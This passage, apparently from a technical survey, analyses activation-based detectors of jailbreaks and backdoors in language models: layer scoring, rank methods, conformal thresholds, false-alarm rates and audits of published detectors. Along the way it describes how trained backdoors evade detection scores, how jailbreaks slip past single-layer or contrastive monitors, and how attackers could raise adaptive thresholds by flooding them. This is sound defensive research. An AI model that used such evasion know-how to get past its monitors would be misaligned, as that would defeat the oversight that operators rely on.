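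Min and colleagues checked whether LCF scores rose just because injections made the inputs longer. They found that longer injections raised the score less than shorter ones, so length is an unlikely explanation. A harder test would add harmless text, such as a forwarded message or a signature, to the same emails and count how often LCF flagged them.

### What using all the layers gained

The main evidence for combining layers comes from backdoor attacks. Min and colleagues compared LCF with a version that scored only the third layer from the end. On Qwen2.5 7B, 14.2% of attacks succeeded against the single-layer version and 0.9% against LCF. The difference was small on the other three models, and the single-layer version did slightly better on Gemma 2 because the signal was concentrated near that layer. LCF also had more false positives on every model, by up to five percentage points.

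Combining layers can hide a signal that appears in only one of them. If the 32 layer scores were independent and Gaussian, an attack that shifted a single layer's score would have to shift it by about 3.4 standard deviations for LCF to catch half of such attacks at a 10% false positive rate. A detector that used only the affected layer would need a shift of 1.3. In tests on Llama 3, whether the full detector or a single layer worked better depended on the backdoor. One backdoor succeeded 30% of the time against the full detector and 0.5% against the single layer, while another succeeded 5.5% of the time against the full detector and 41.5% against the single layer.

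All-layer scoring was also harder to evade than single-layer scoring when Min and colleagues trained three backdoors specifically to keep the score low. At a moderate setting of that training, 35% to 98.5% of attacks evaded the single-layer version, while at most 15.5% evaded the all-layer version. An attacker who trains a backdoor can change the model's weights, unlike someone who only writes prompts.

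### Ranking reference prompts at every layer

MTK replaces distances with ranks. At each layer, it sorts a bank of 800 harmless and 800 plainly harmful reference prompts by distance from the new prompt, then averages the ranks of the ten nearest harmless ones. If the ten nearest prompts are all harmless, the average is (1 + 2 + … + 10)/10 = 5.5, the lowest possible value. Each harmful prompt that ranks ahead of any of the ten nearest harmless ones raises the average.

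A smaller example has three harmless reference prompts (a soup recipe, a question about train times and a request for a bomb-shaped cake) and two harmful ones (requests for a bomb and for malware). The new prompt is a jailbreak that asks for bomb-making instructions as a scene in a film. The table below shows its distances from the five reference prompts, and the last column gives the average rank of the two nearest harmless ones.

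| Layer | Soup | Trains | Cake | Bomb | Malware | Ranks of the two nearest harmless prompts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 10 | 6 | 2 | 5 | 3 and 4 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 7 | 8 | 4 | 3 | 6 | 2 and 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 5 | 6 | 2 | 7 | 9 | 1 and 2 | 1.5 |

The jailbreak becomes the sequence (3.5, 3, 1.5). A question about baking bread would probably give (1.5, 1.5, 1.5). The two prompts have the same rank at layer 3, so a detector that used only that layer would miss the attack.

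*Beyond AUROC* (2026), which uses MTK as a case study, writes the average rank at one layer as

r = (k + 1)/2 + (m₁ + … + m_k)/k,

where k is the number of harmless neighbours and m_j is the number of harmful prompts that rank ahead of the j-th nearest harmless one. At layer 1, both harmful prompts rank ahead of both neighbours, so r = 1.5 + (2 + 2)/2 = 3.5. The harmless prompts contribute a constant, and all the variation comes from the harmful ones.

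This gives MTK some information about harmful prompts, which a safe-only detector lacks. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless reference prompts, m_k/k roughly estimates how dense openly harmful prompts are near the new prompt, relative to harmless ones. It therefore resembles the likelihood ratio, except that the numerator describes openly harmful prompts instead of jailbreaks.

An isolation forest then scores the whole sequence using 500 random trees, each built from the rank sequences of up to 512 harmless prompts. Each tree splits its sequences at a random rank in a randomly chosen layer, then keeps splitting the resulting groups the same way. Unusual sequences tend to end up alone after a few splits, so fewer splits mean a higher anomaly score. If nearly all harmless prompts have an average rank near 1.5 at layer 1, a single split at 2.5 separates the jailbreak from them. The threshold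 is the score exceeded by a chosen share of harmless prompts, such as 5%.

### How well the ranks worked

Zhang and colleagues tested ten kinds of jailbreak, including GCG suffixes, persuasive rewriting and translation into Zulu. The attackers did not know about the detector in these tests. On Llama 2 7B, the AUROC ranged from 0.922 to 0.961 and averaged 0.940. The averages on Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B were 0.944, 0.953 and 0.923. With a bank of images and text, MTK averaged 0.940 and 0.924 on two models that accept images.

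Recall depends heavily on how many false alarms the operator accepts. For GCG jailbreaks, it was 93% at a false positive rate of 5%, 74% at 1% and 19% at 0.1%.

Harmless prompts with alarming words, such as the request for a bomb-shaped cake, are a harder test. With the threshold set to flag 5% of ordinary prompts, MTK flagged 2% of the alarming ones and 95% of GCG jailbreaks on Llama 2. HSF, the detector that classifies the last tokens' activations, flagged 32% of the alarming prompts and 38% of the jailbreaks.

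Surprisingly, MTK flagged alarming but harmless prompts less often than ordinary ones, probably because a quarter of its harmless bank comes from the same collection as these test prompts, which gives them close harmless neighbours. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that MTK needs such prompts in its bank. They also kept only the ones that the model had not refused, reasoning that no detector based on the model's own activations could classify the others as harmless. The 2% figure therefore excludes the prompts most likely to cause false alarms.

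To show that the bank was not the whole explanation, they added alarming prompts to the other detectors' training data. HSF's false alarm rate on such prompts fell only from 32% to 27%, and its recall fell from 38% to 23%. This suggests that the ranks help. But even without added training data, SmoothLLM, which checks whether small changes to the prompt change the model's answer, flagged 95% of the jailbreaks and only 4% of the alarming prompts.

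The comparison between detectors also depends on the harmless test prompts. GradCuff, an earlier gradient-based method, caught 90% of GCG jailbreaks at a 5% false positive rate in the test with alarming prompts. That implies an AUROC of at least 0.855 against ordinary prompts, yet GradCuff's AUROC for GCG on Llama 2 was 0.570 in the main comparison. The two tests used harmless prompts from different collections, which may explain the gap. MTK had the best AUROC in 31 of the 40 combinations of model and attack, but different harmless prompts could change that count.

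MTK is sensitive to its settings too. On three attacks against Llama 2, the AUROC averaged 0.938 with 800 prompts of each kind in the bank, 0.838 with 200 and 0.906 with 1,600. Replacing the isolation forest with a one-class support vector machine lowered the average to 0.878. When the bank used one harmless and one harmful collection, the average over different pairs was 0.880. The default bank size and anomaly detector scored highest, although Zhang and colleagues call these results robust. An operator without jailbreaks to test on could not have made the comparisons.

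In an outside test, *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) found that MTK blocked 41% of the attack prompts that had previously succeeded against Llama 2, a much lower figure than MTK's recall. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the experiment measured how well a system handles a stream of attacks when a new source appears, and it comes from an earlier version of that paper with a different protocol.

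All four text models date from 2023 or 2024. Safety training and model design have changed since then, and newer models may not show the same drift from harmful neighbours to harmless ones.

### What both methods assume about harmless prompts

LCF requires new harmless prompts to produce the same kinds of update between layers as the 200 calibration prompts. Min and colleagues motivate it with the idea that a harmless prompt's activation changes smoothly from layer to layer, while an attack causes sudden jumps, but the score doesn't measure smoothness. If every harmless prompt produced a large jump at layer 10, that jump would be part of the mean and would add nothing to the score.

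That requirement was not met when the type of text changed. Calibration on general instructions did not transfer to emails or coding questions, so Min and colleagues calibrated separately on each. The operator of an email assistant can calibrate on emails, but a general chatbot receives emails, coding questions and many other kinds of text, and LCF uses one mean and one standard deviation per coordinate for all of them.

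MTK assumes that harmless prompts have mostly harmless neighbours at every layer, and that a jailbreak moves closer to harmful requests in at least some layers. It does not assume that the activations follow any particular distribution. Doubling all the distances at a layer would not change the ranks.

Ranks can't show when a prompt is far from everything in the bank. In the example, distances of 100, 101 and 102 from the harmless prompts and 103 and 104 from the harmful ones would still give the lowest possible rank. A new kind of attack could therefore pass only because it lies slightly closer to the harmless prompts, while a harmless question in a language missing from the bank could be flagged because it lies slightly closer to the harmful ones. LCF would probably flag both, since it responds to unfamiliarity.

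This difference may explain why the two papers disagree about which layers matter. On Llama 3 8B, Min and colleagues found GCG and DAN jailbreaks most unusual in the earliest layers, where strange token strings disturb processing. On the same model, Zhang and colleagues got better results from the later half of the layers than from the earlier half, and the best results from all layers together. Resemblance to a harmful request depends on the prompt's meaning, which builds up gradually across the layers. So the best layer depends on the scoring rule as well as the model and the attack.

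Neither method makes much use of the order of the layers, although they are described in terms of trajectories. An isolation forest and the final step of LCF would both give equivalent results if someone shuffled the layers in the same way for every prompt. A prompt that drifts from harmful neighbours to harmless ones counts as unusual only because its ranks are high at particular layers. A detector that modelled the drift might need fewer reference prompts, but it would rely on future jailbreaks drifting in the same way.

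## Setting the threshold and limiting false alarms

Every scoring rule described so far gives each prompt a number, and the operator has to decide how high that number must be before the system acts. Measuring recall at each threshold requires harmful examples, but an operator who has only harmless prompts can still control the false positive rate.

### A threshold from held-out scores

The engineer scores harmless prompts that were not used to fit the detector. Suppose there are 19 of them and the target false positive rate is 10%. The engineer sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the 18th as the threshold. If the next harmless prompt comes from the same traffic, then when ranked with the other 19, its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 positions. The detector flags the prompt only if its score ranks in the top two, which has a probability of 2/20, or 10%.

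With m held-out prompts and a target rate α, the threshold is the k-th lowest score, where

k = (m + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

The probability that a new harmless prompt scores above this threshold is then at most α. This result comes from conformal prediction, a set of methods that turn any score into a decision with a known error rate. It holds for samples of any size and doesn't require the activations to be Gaussian or the detector to be accurate. A detector that assigned random scores would also have the right false positive rate, but its recall would be no higher than that rate.

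A lower target false-alarm rate requires more held-out prompts. A rate of 1% requires at least 99, because with fewer the formula gives a threshold higher than any score in the sample. A rate of 0.1% requires at least 999.

The guarantee also holds only on average over the sets of held-out prompts that the engineer might have drawn. With 99 prompts and a 1% target, the true false positive rate has about a one in seven chance of exceeding 2%. With 999 prompts, the true rate lies between about 0.5% and 1.7% for 95% of the possible sets.

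Chen and colleagues prove a bound that applies to the particular set an engineer has. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true false positive rate is at most

α + √(ln(2/δ) / (2m)).

With 999 prompts and δ at 5%, the second term is 4.3 percentage points, so a 1% target guarantees only a false alarm rate below 5.3%. The bound is conservative because it holds for every possible threshold at once. With 41,000 prompts, roughly the number that Chen and colleagues held out from fitting, the second term drops to 0.7 points.

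They propose this procedure for deployment but did not use it in their own experiments. They set the 5% threshold using the same harmless examples on which they measured performance. Feng and colleagues did the same at 1% with 2,160 harmless conversations, so about 22 conversations determined the threshold. Both groups therefore chose their false positive rates and did not test whether new traffic of the same kind would match them. For a threshold based on 2,160 conversations, we expect the true rate on such traffic to be between about 0.6% and 1.5%.

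### What exchangeability rules out

The conformal guarantee assumes that the held-out scores and the new score are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. This holds when the prompts are drawn independently from traffic that doesn't change. Calibrating on prompts that were also used for fitting breaks the assumption, because those prompts tend to score lower than new ones, as LCF's calibration prompts probably did.

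Changes in traffic also break exchangeability. Suppose 3% of harmless prompts now come from a new group of users and the rest are as before. If the detector flags everything the new group writes, a false positive rate of 1% becomes about 4%. In general, the rate can rise by as much as the share of traffic that has changed, and the rise won't show up in the old held-out scores.

The operator can notice such a change by watching the share of traffic that the detector flags, which should stay close to the target if attacks are rare. A jump means either unfamiliar harmless prompts or a wave of attacks, and someone has to read the flagged prompts to find out which.

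Resetting the threshold on recent traffic takes little work because it needs almost no labels. If 0.1% of recent prompts are harmful, a threshold that flags the top 1% of all prompts flags between 0.9% and 1% of the harmless ones. However, attackers can raise the threshold by sending enough high-scoring prompts to fill the top 1%, which lets their other attacks pass more easily.

Even when the traffic doesn't change, the guarantee limits the false alarm rate only for harmless prompts as a whole. Chen and colleagues' threshold on Llama 3 8B flagged no harmless examples in most clusters, but over half of those in a few others. An operator can set a separate threshold for each cluster, but each then needs its own held-out sample. With 100 clusters and a 1% target, the operator needs at least 9,900 harmless prompts, 99 from each cluster.

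### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a chatbot receives 1,000,000 prompts, of which 1,000 are harmful. FreqMask-KM, the simpler of Chen and colleagues' two detectors, had a recall of 45.7% on Llama 3 8B at a false positive rate of 5%. At those rates, it would catch 457 of the harmful prompts and flag 49,950 of the 999,000 harmless ones. Its precision, the share of flagged prompts that are harmful, would be 457/50,407, or about 0.9%.

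The next table repeats the calculation at lower false positive rates with the same recall. Keeping recall the same is optimistic, because a stricter threshold also misses more attacks, as MTK's results on GCG jailbreaks showed.

| False positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 457 | 49,950 | 0.9% |
| 1% | 457 | 9,990 | 4.4% |
| 0.1% | 457 | 999 | 31% |

An alarm from this detector multiplies the odds that a prompt is harmful by the recall divided by the false positive rate, 0.457/0.05, or about 9. But the odds start at 1 to 999, so after an alarm they are only about 1 to 109. On a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, the same detector would have a precision of 90%.

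The false positive rate would have to be about 0.046% for half of the alarms to be genuine. Setting a threshold that strict with the conformal method would require at least 2,200 held-out harmless prompts, and many more for a stable result.

The harm from false alarms depends on how the system responds to flagged prompts. If it refuses them, a 5% false alarm rate means refusing one harmless request in 20. If people review them, 50,407 alarms at one minute each would take 840 hours. Suspending accounts after a single alarm would be worse, because a user who sends 100 harmless prompts would have a 63% chance of being suspended even at a 1% false alarm rate, if the errors are independent.

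In practice, false alarms cluster by user, because a user whose language or subject is missing from the reference set may trigger one with almost every prompt. Chen and colleagues warn that an operator may respond to these users' complaints by loosening the threshold, which lets more harmful prompts through.

### The Swahili test

Feng and colleagues' Swahili test shows that unfamiliar harmless text can push false alarms far above the rate a threshold was set for. They machine-translated the 500 test conversations into Swahili and set each threshold to flag 1% of familiar harmless conversations. With detectors based on Google's Gemma 2 9B, adding a perplexity score to the guard model raised the share of Swahili conversations flagged from zero to 10.9%, compared with 98.4% for the Mahalanobis score.

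If Swahili made up 1% of harmless traffic, the overall false positive rate of the combined guard and Mahalanobis detector would rise only from 1% to about 2%. An operator watching the overall rate might accept this, even though half of all false alarms would fall on Swahili speakers, who could hardly use the product.

With 20 harmless Swahili conversations added to the Gaussian fit, the combined detector flagged only 7.6% of the test conversations, and its average recall on the seven unseen kinds of failure was still 44.8%. The paper concludes that developers can easily remove false alarms of this kind once they have checked that the flagged conversations are harmless.

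The result is encouraging, but 7.6% is still well above the 1% target. The test conversations were translations from a single source, and conversations with real Swahili speakers would vary more. The unchanged recall is only weak evidence that harmful Swahili conversations would still be flagged, because none of the seven kinds of failure consists of such conversations. The added examples may have made all Swahili look normal, including harmful content. The guard model flagged no harmless Swahili, but it might not flag harmful Swahili either.

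The repair also depends on someone reviewing the flagged prompts. If an operator added them all to the reference set without review, nearly one in 100 additions would be an attack at a precision of 0.9%. Even a small share of attacks can hide others like them, as in the masking calculation.

### Recalibrating cluster by cluster

Chen and colleagues tried a different fix for the same problem. They added two harmless collections that were missing from the reference set: 10,042 examples from HellaSwag, a test of common sense, and 43,835 requests for help from HH-RLHF. They then measured how well FreqMask-KM distinguished harmful examples from all harmless ones, familiar and new. On three of the six models, its AUROC was below 0.5, so it tended to score harmless examples as more anomalous than harmful ones.

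They corrected the scores with a small set of labelled examples. FreqMask-KM assigns each input to its nearest cluster c and gives it an anomaly score s. The calibrated score is

g = a_c s + b_c,

where each cluster has its own pair of numbers a_c and b_c. One threshold on g then applies to every cluster. Using the same pair for all clusters would achieve nothing, because stretching and shifting all the scores together leaves their order unchanged.

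Suppose the threshold is 40, new harmless prompts fall in one cluster with scores around 50, and attacks fall in another with scores around 30. The uncalibrated detector flags the harmless prompts and passes the attacks. If calibration subtracts 30 from scores in the first cluster and adds 20 to scores in the second, the scores become about 20 and 50, which corrects both errors.

This works only if harmful and new harmless inputs fall in different clusters, and in this experiment they mostly did. Half the new harmless examples lay in one to three clusters, and on every model these were different from the few clusters that held half the harmful examples.

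Chen and colleagues estimated a_c and b_c by logistic regression on 1% of the harmful examples, 1% of the new harmless ones and half of the familiar harmless ones. Because many clusters had few or no labelled examples, they added a penalty that pulled each cluster's pair towards a pair fitted to all the examples together. Clusters with no labelled examples used that common pair.

In the next table, the last two columns use the threshold that flags 5% of familiar harmless examples.

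| Model | AUROC, before and after | New harmless examples flagged | Harmful examples caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | 0.265 → 0.986 | 92.0% → 0.2% | 0.0% → 97.0% |
| Ministral 8B | 0.522 → 0.973 | 73.0% → 1.2% | 5.1% → 84.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.712 → 0.978 | 15.5% → 1.5% | 13.7% → 91.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.386 → 0.985 | 83.2% → 0.3% | 0.0% → 97.8% |
| GPT-oss 20B | 0.750 → 0.969 | 12.3% → 4.1% | 29.5% → 77.7% |
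| Gemma 4 26B | 0.454 → 0.962 | 62.2% → 2.6% | 0.4% → 68.1% |

The uncalibrated recall on Llama 3 is 13.7% in this experiment, compared with 45.7% in the main experiment at the same false positive rate. The main experiment averaged recall over three kinds of harmful data, whereas this one pools all the harmful examples, so the largest collection probably dominates. At 13.7% recall, the detector in the base-rate calculation would catch 137 attacks, and its precision would be under 0.3%. Calibration would raise precision to only about 1.8%, because the detector would still flag 5% of familiar harmless prompts.

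The improvement is large but requires labelled harmful examples, although roughly ten of each kind were enough to raise the AUROC to between 0.730 and 0.892. The calibrated detector is therefore no longer safe-only, and it may no longer be an anomaly detector. In some clusters on every model, harmful inputs lie closer to the centre than harmless ones. The method allows a_c to be negative in these clusters, which makes the detector flag their most typical inputs.

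Much of the improvement could come from learning which clusters contain harm. Chen and colleagues point out that setting a_c to zero gives a rule that ignores the anomaly score and labels whole clusters harmful or harmless. In their figures for Qwen2 1.5B, at least 61% of the harmful examples would have to change clusters for their distribution across clusters to match that of familiar harmless ones. By a rough estimate, such a rule could therefore classify about 80% of a balanced set correctly.

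The calibration examples came from the same two harmless collections and the same three kinds of harm as the test examples. The experiment shows that a few labels can correct known errors, but it didn't test a third kind of harmless text or new attacks that fall in a cluster whose scores the calibration has lowered.

### Comparing distances to harmless and harmful prompts

In *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring*, Hua and colleagues argue that these false alarms follow from training on harmless data alone. A detector trained this way can measure how unfamiliar an input is, but not whether it is malicious. Their evidence is that JailDAM loses precision on unfamiliar harmless inputs. The Swahili and new-domain tests show the same weakness in detectors that read activations.

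Their alternative, Representational Contrastive Scoring, also measures how close an input is to known attacks. Suppose a harmless question about a medical scan and a jailbreak are both at distance 12 from the nearest harmless data. A detector that uses only harmless data gives them the same score. If the question is at distance 20 from the nearest known attacks and the jailbreak is at distance 5, subtracting the distance to attacks from the distance to harmless data gives 12 − 20 = −8 for the question and 12 − 5 = 7 for the jailbreak.

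The method has three steps:

1. Choose a layer by comparing pairs of nearly identical harmless and harmful prompts, such as one about sniping deals on a shopping site and one about sniping a person there. The best layers are those where the two groups lie furthest apart relative to their spread.
2. Train a small network to reduce each last-token activation from about 4,096 numbers to 256. Training groups inputs from the same dataset together and moves the harmless and harmful averages apart.
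3. Score a new input by its distance to harmless data minus its distance to harmful data.

The paper tests two versions of the last step. Mahalanobis Contrastive Detection (MCD) fits a Gaussian to each dataset and uses the distances to the nearest harmless and nearest harmful Gaussians. K-nearest Contrastive Detection (KCD) uses the distances to the 50th nearest harmless and 50th nearest harmful examples, so it makes no assumption about the shape of the data.

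Both scores are rough substitutes for the likelihood ratio. For two Gaussians whose covariance matrices have the same determinant, the log of the ratio is half the difference between the squared distances. MCD subtracts the distances without squaring them, so MCD and the ratio favor the same Gaussian but can rank inputs differently.

Hua and colleagues tested the method on models that accept images and text, using equal numbers of harmful and harmless inputs. For one large collection of attacks, they trained on two families and tested on a third. They also built a contrastive version of JailDAM, with a second network trained on malicious inputs. The next table shows the layer with the highest AUROC for each version of their method, averaged over 20 runs.

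| Detector | Model read | AUROC | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JailDAM | Separate encoder | 0.789 | 70.6% | 27.1% |
| Contrastive JailDAM | Separate encoder | 0.915 | 93.4% | 24.4% |
| KCD | LLaVA | 0.977 | 94.1% | 10.1% |
| MCD | LLaVA | 0.986 | 97.2% | 15.2% |
| KCD | Qwen2.5-VL | 0.963 | 96.1% | 17.8% |
| MCD | Qwen2.5-VL | 0.981 | 98.2% | 24.2% |

The contrast clearly improves the ranking, raising JailDAM's AUROC by 0.126. Both versions of JailDAM use the same encoder, so comparing them isolates the contrast's effect. Although the contrast is meant to reduce false alarms, at the chosen thresholds it mostly improves recall and hardly changes the false positive rate.

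Those thresholds would raise too many false alarms in a real chatbot. Hua and colleagues chose them to balance the two kinds of error on data held out from the training set. If 1,000 of 1,000,000 prompts were harmful, KCD on LLaVA would produce 941 true alarms and about 100,900 false ones, a precision of 0.9%. Hua and colleagues argue that an operator can set a stricter threshold, such as one with a false positive rate below 1%, and that recall would stay high because the AUROC is high. But ShieldGemma's results showed that a high AUROC doesn't ensure high recall at a strict threshold.

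The false positive rate also varied between runs that differed only in their random seed. For KCD on LLaVA, it averaged 10.1%, with a standard deviation of 6.1 percentage points. Hua and colleagues attribute the variation to training a network with about a million parameters on only 2,000 examples, and expect more data to reduce it.

Contrastive detectors need harmful examples, so they can miss attacks unlike the ones they were given. Suppose a new kind of attack lies at distance 30 from all harmless data and 31 from all known attacks. A safe-only detector would flag it as highly unusual, but its contrastive score is 30 − 31 = −1, so a contrastive detector would let it through. Hua and colleagues' results show this gap, since KCD and MCD were the two detectors that missed attacks spread over several turns. Five to ten examples of these attacks were enough to improve detection greatly, with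 little effect on detection of other attacks.

Safe-only and contrastive detectors both need new examples as traffic changes, but the examples a safe-only detector needs are easier to find. It flags new kinds of harmless prompts, so the operator can find the examples needed to correct it among its alarms. A contrastive detector that misses a new kind of attack raises no alarm, so the operator may learn of the attack only after it has succeeded.

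## Checking that the detector responds to harm

An operator can control the false positive rate without knowing what the detector responds to, but must rule out other explanations for its recall before claiming that it detects harm. Most tests take harmful prompts from one collection and harmless prompts from another, and the collections also differ in length, punctuation, phrasing and subject. Safe-only detectors are especially prone to this problem because they flag any departure from the reference set.

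### Clues that have nothing to do with harm

How an engineer reads the activations affects which surface features can influence the score. The activation at the last token depends heavily on the token itself, so prompts that end in full stops can stand out from prompts that end in words.

Prompt length can affect the anomaly score if the engineer combines token activations by taking the largest value of each coordinate. Suppose a coordinate's values at different tokens were independent and followed a standard normal distribution. The largest value would average 1.54 in a ten-token prompt and 2.16 in a 40-token prompt. Every coordinate would shift in the same way, and a Mahalanobis distance adds up such shifts. A detector fitted to short harmless prompts would then flag long prompts regardless of their content.

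Differences in phrasing and topic are harder to remove. AdvBench consists almost entirely of commands to write, create or develop something, and many of them concern hacking or fraud. If the reference set contains few such commands and nothing about computer security, a harmless request for a tutorial on passwords may look as unusual as a request for malware.

### Keeping the form and removing the harm

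Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, tested how much supervised probes rely on such clues. They trained each probe on last-token activations from one harmful and one harmless collection. The probes were more than 98% accurate on other prompts from the same two collections. But a classifier that used only counts of words and short phrases was 84% to 100% accurate, and usually above 95%. The comparison suggests that the probes relied on such clues but doesn't prove it, because a word like "bomb" is real evidence of harm.

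In their next, more informative experiment, they had GPT-4o replace the harmful part of each prompt while keeping its grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". They then had it paraphrase these harmless rewrites to change their form as well. The table shows results for probes trained with Alpaca as the harmless collection.

| Model | Harmful collection | Accuracy on original prompts | Harmless rewrites flagged | Flagged after paraphrasing |
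|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | AdvBench | 99.0% | 75.6% | 17.3% |
| Gemma 3 4B | HarmBench | 98.6% | 75.5% | 9.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | AdvBench | 99.5% | 79.4% | 4.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | HarmBench | 99.3% | 79.0% | 2.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | AdvBench | 99.5% | 73.6% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | HarmBench | 99.5% | 63.5% | 0.0% |

The probes flagged most of the harmless rewrites, but far fewer once the phrasing changed. They also flagged 40% to 80% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, a collection of alarmingly worded prompts, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. So both phrasing and vocabulary influenced the probes.

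Probes that rely on a prompt's form can do worse than guessing on a new collection. A probe on Llama 3.1 8B, trained on Alpaca and a collection called ForbiddenQuestions, was 99.4% accurate on those two sources but classified only 15.2% of AdvBench prompts as harmful. A probe on the 70-billion-parameter version classified only 0.4% as harmful. This is probably because the harmful training prompts were questions and most of the harmless ones were instructions. A probe that learned this difference would classify AdvBench prompts as harmless, since they are instructions.

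Wang and colleagues conclude that probes learn superficial patterns instead of harmfulness. This describes these probes fairly, but it doesn't show that the activations lack information about harm, because the training data didn't penalize probes for relying on form. Llorente-Saguer's probes, trained on AdvBench and Alpaca, which both consist of instructions, transferred well to two other collections of harmful prompts. He also measured AUROC, which can stay high even when a threshold chosen on the old data no longer fits the new data.

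An engineer can teach a supervised probe to ignore a prompt's form by adding harmless rewrites to its training data. For a detector built only from safe prompts, the engineer can add the rewrites to the reference set instead. This will reduce false alarms on the rewrites, but recall will also fall if the detector had been catching harmful prompts by their form.

### Designing a test that the detector could fail

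Matched pairs, such as the bomb and bread prompts, give the most direct check. For each pair, the engineer records whether the harmful prompt gets the higher score. A detector that responds only to form will get about half the pairs right, even if its AUROC on the full collections is 0.98. The pairs should include many kinds of harm, because a detector whose training data simply lacked text about explosives would pass a test made up only of bomb and bread prompts.

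Using several collections for each class makes it harder to mistake a collection's style for harm. In his follow-up on probes, Llorente-Saguer paired each of three harmful collections with each of two harmless ones, and the lowest AUROC for any single model across the six pairs was 0.941. Comparing two harmless collections with each other is also useful, because if the detector consistently scores one higher, it is responding to something other than harm.

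A baseline that uses only surface features shows how easy the test is. For a detector fitted only to safe prompts, the fairest baseline is also fitted only to safe prompts, such as a Gaussian over the length, punctuation and common words of the reference prompts. If this baseline does nearly as well as the activation-based detector, the test gives little reason to use activations.

Engineers should also hold out whole families of attacks for testing. Jailbreaks made by one method often share a role-play opening or a type of suffix, so a random split puts near-copies in both halves. This matters even for a detector trained only on safe prompts, because its designers may have used one half to choose the layer or the scoring rule.

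Finally, an evaluation needs to report results by source and by type of harm. When Llorente-Saguer set ShieldGemma's threshold to flag 1% of Alpaca prompts, ShieldGemma caught 80% to 95% of the harmful prompts, depending on the collection. With a threshold that flagged 1% of XSTest prompts, it caught only 15% to 31%. An average over types of harm can also be misleading. The guard model that Feng and colleagues trained had an average recall of 31% on unseen failures, but its recall on individual types ranged from zero to 83%.

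### Auditing LatentBiopsy

LatentBiopsy, the angle score that Llorente-Saguer published in March 2026, is a good detector to audit because he reports enough detail for others to check it. It computes

θ = arccos(x · c / ‖x‖),

where x is the last-token activation and c is the direction, with length 1, along which the 200 reference activations vary most. Dividing by the length of x removes differences in magnitude, which tends to grow from layer to layer.

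The detector was tested on base, chat and abliterated versions of Qwen3.5-0.8B and Qwen2.5-0.5B. On all six models, it separated AdvBench prompts from held-out Alpaca prompts with an AUROC of at least 0.937. It separated AdvBench from XSTest with an AUROC of 1.000 on all six, so all 520 harmful prompts scored higher than all 250 alarming but harmless ones.

The perfect score is suspicious. XSTest is meant to be difficult, yet the detector separated it from AdvBench better than it separated ordinary instructions from AdvBench. It did so at every layer, including the earliest, where the model has done little to process a prompt's meaning. XSTest consists mostly of short questions and AdvBench of commands, so this difference in form could explain the result.

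Comparing the two harmless collections supports this explanation. In the chat version of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a random Alpaca prompt scored higher than a random XSTest prompt about 72% of the time (calculated here from the published rank correlation). Neither collection is harmful, so some other difference between them must have affected the scores.

All the harmful prompts came from AdvBench, and Llorente-Saguer names its narrow sentence template as the study's main empirical limitation. He also used these prompts to choose the layer, though this can only have improved the results slightly.

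Another limitation is that both model families come from Alibaba. His follow-up added Llama and Gemma models, stripped the final punctuation and tested a related safe-only angle score. The angle score's AUROC was between 0.511 and 0.570 on the six Llama and Gemma models. Across all 12 models it averaged 0.607, while scoring prompts along a random direction averaged 0.641 and did better on seven. These figures overstate the performance of both methods, because he reversed any score whose AUROC fell below 0.5, which an operator without harmful examples could not do.

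The follow-up measured the angle from the average harmless activation instead of c, and took the largest value of each coordinate over all tokens instead of reading the last token, so it is not an exact repeat. The role of punctuation is also uncertain. Llorente-Saguer reports that all his AdvBench prompts ended in full stops, but the prompts in other public copies don't, so the full stops may come from his copy. Repeating the original method with matched punctuation and several harmful collections would show how much of the first result was due to harm.

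Harmful prompts had larger angles than harmless ones in Qwen3.5 and smaller angles in Qwen2.5. Llorente-Saguer treats the cause as an open question, but the sign of c is arbitrary, because the activations vary just as much along −c. Reversing c changes every θ to π − θ. In the Qwen2.5 base model, this changes the average angle from 1.82 to 1.32 for harmless prompts and from 1.36 to 1.78 for harmful ones. Harmful prompts then have the larger angles, as in Qwen3.5, so the two families may not differ in this respect.

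### Testing the bell curve against the published results

LatentBiopsy's score assumes that harmless angles follow a bell curve. This can be checked against the published figures for Qwen3.5-0.8B-Base, where harmless angles had a mean of 1.161 (standard deviation 0.272) and harmful angles had a mean of 1.811 (standard deviation 0.034).

If both groups followed bell curves, the false positive rate at 90% recall would be as follows:

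1. To catch 90% of harmful prompts, the threshold must lie 1.28 standard deviations below their mean, at 1.811 − 1.28 × 0.034 ≈ 1.767.
2. This is (1.767 − 1.161)/0.272 ≈ 2.23 standard deviations from the harmless mean.
3. A bell curve has about 1.3% of its values beyond that distance on each side. The score counts both sides, so the false positive rate should be about 2.6%.

The paper reports a precision of 0.928 at 90% recall, with 520 prompts in each group. At that recall, the detector correctly flags 468 harmful prompts. It raises 468/0.928 ≈ 504 alarms in total, so 36 are false. The false positive rate is therefore 36/520, or about 7%.

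The same calculation for the other five models predicts false positive rates of 2.6% to 3.2%, while the published precision implies 10% to 13%.

To explain the gap, the harmless angles must have more extreme values than a bell curve would produce, whatever the shape of the harmful distribution. If the harmless angles followed a bell curve, a 7% false positive rate would need a threshold near 1.654, which is 4.6 standard deviations below the harmful mean. In any distribution, at most about 4.5% of values can lie that far below the mean, but the detector missed 10% of the harmful prompts.

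An operator who calculated the threshold from the fitted curve, instead of measuring it on held-out prompts, would therefore get more than twice as many false alarms as expected.

Judging by these figures, the detector would probably also catch very few harmful prompts at a strict threshold. Harmful prompts lie only about 2.4 standard deviations from the harmless mean, while a 1% false positive rate requires a threshold of 2.58 even if the harmless prompts follow a bell curve. Recall would then be about 7%, despite the AUROC of 0.964. The harmless prompts include more extreme values than a bell curve predicts, so recall would probably be lower.

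### When the behaviour changes but the text hardly does

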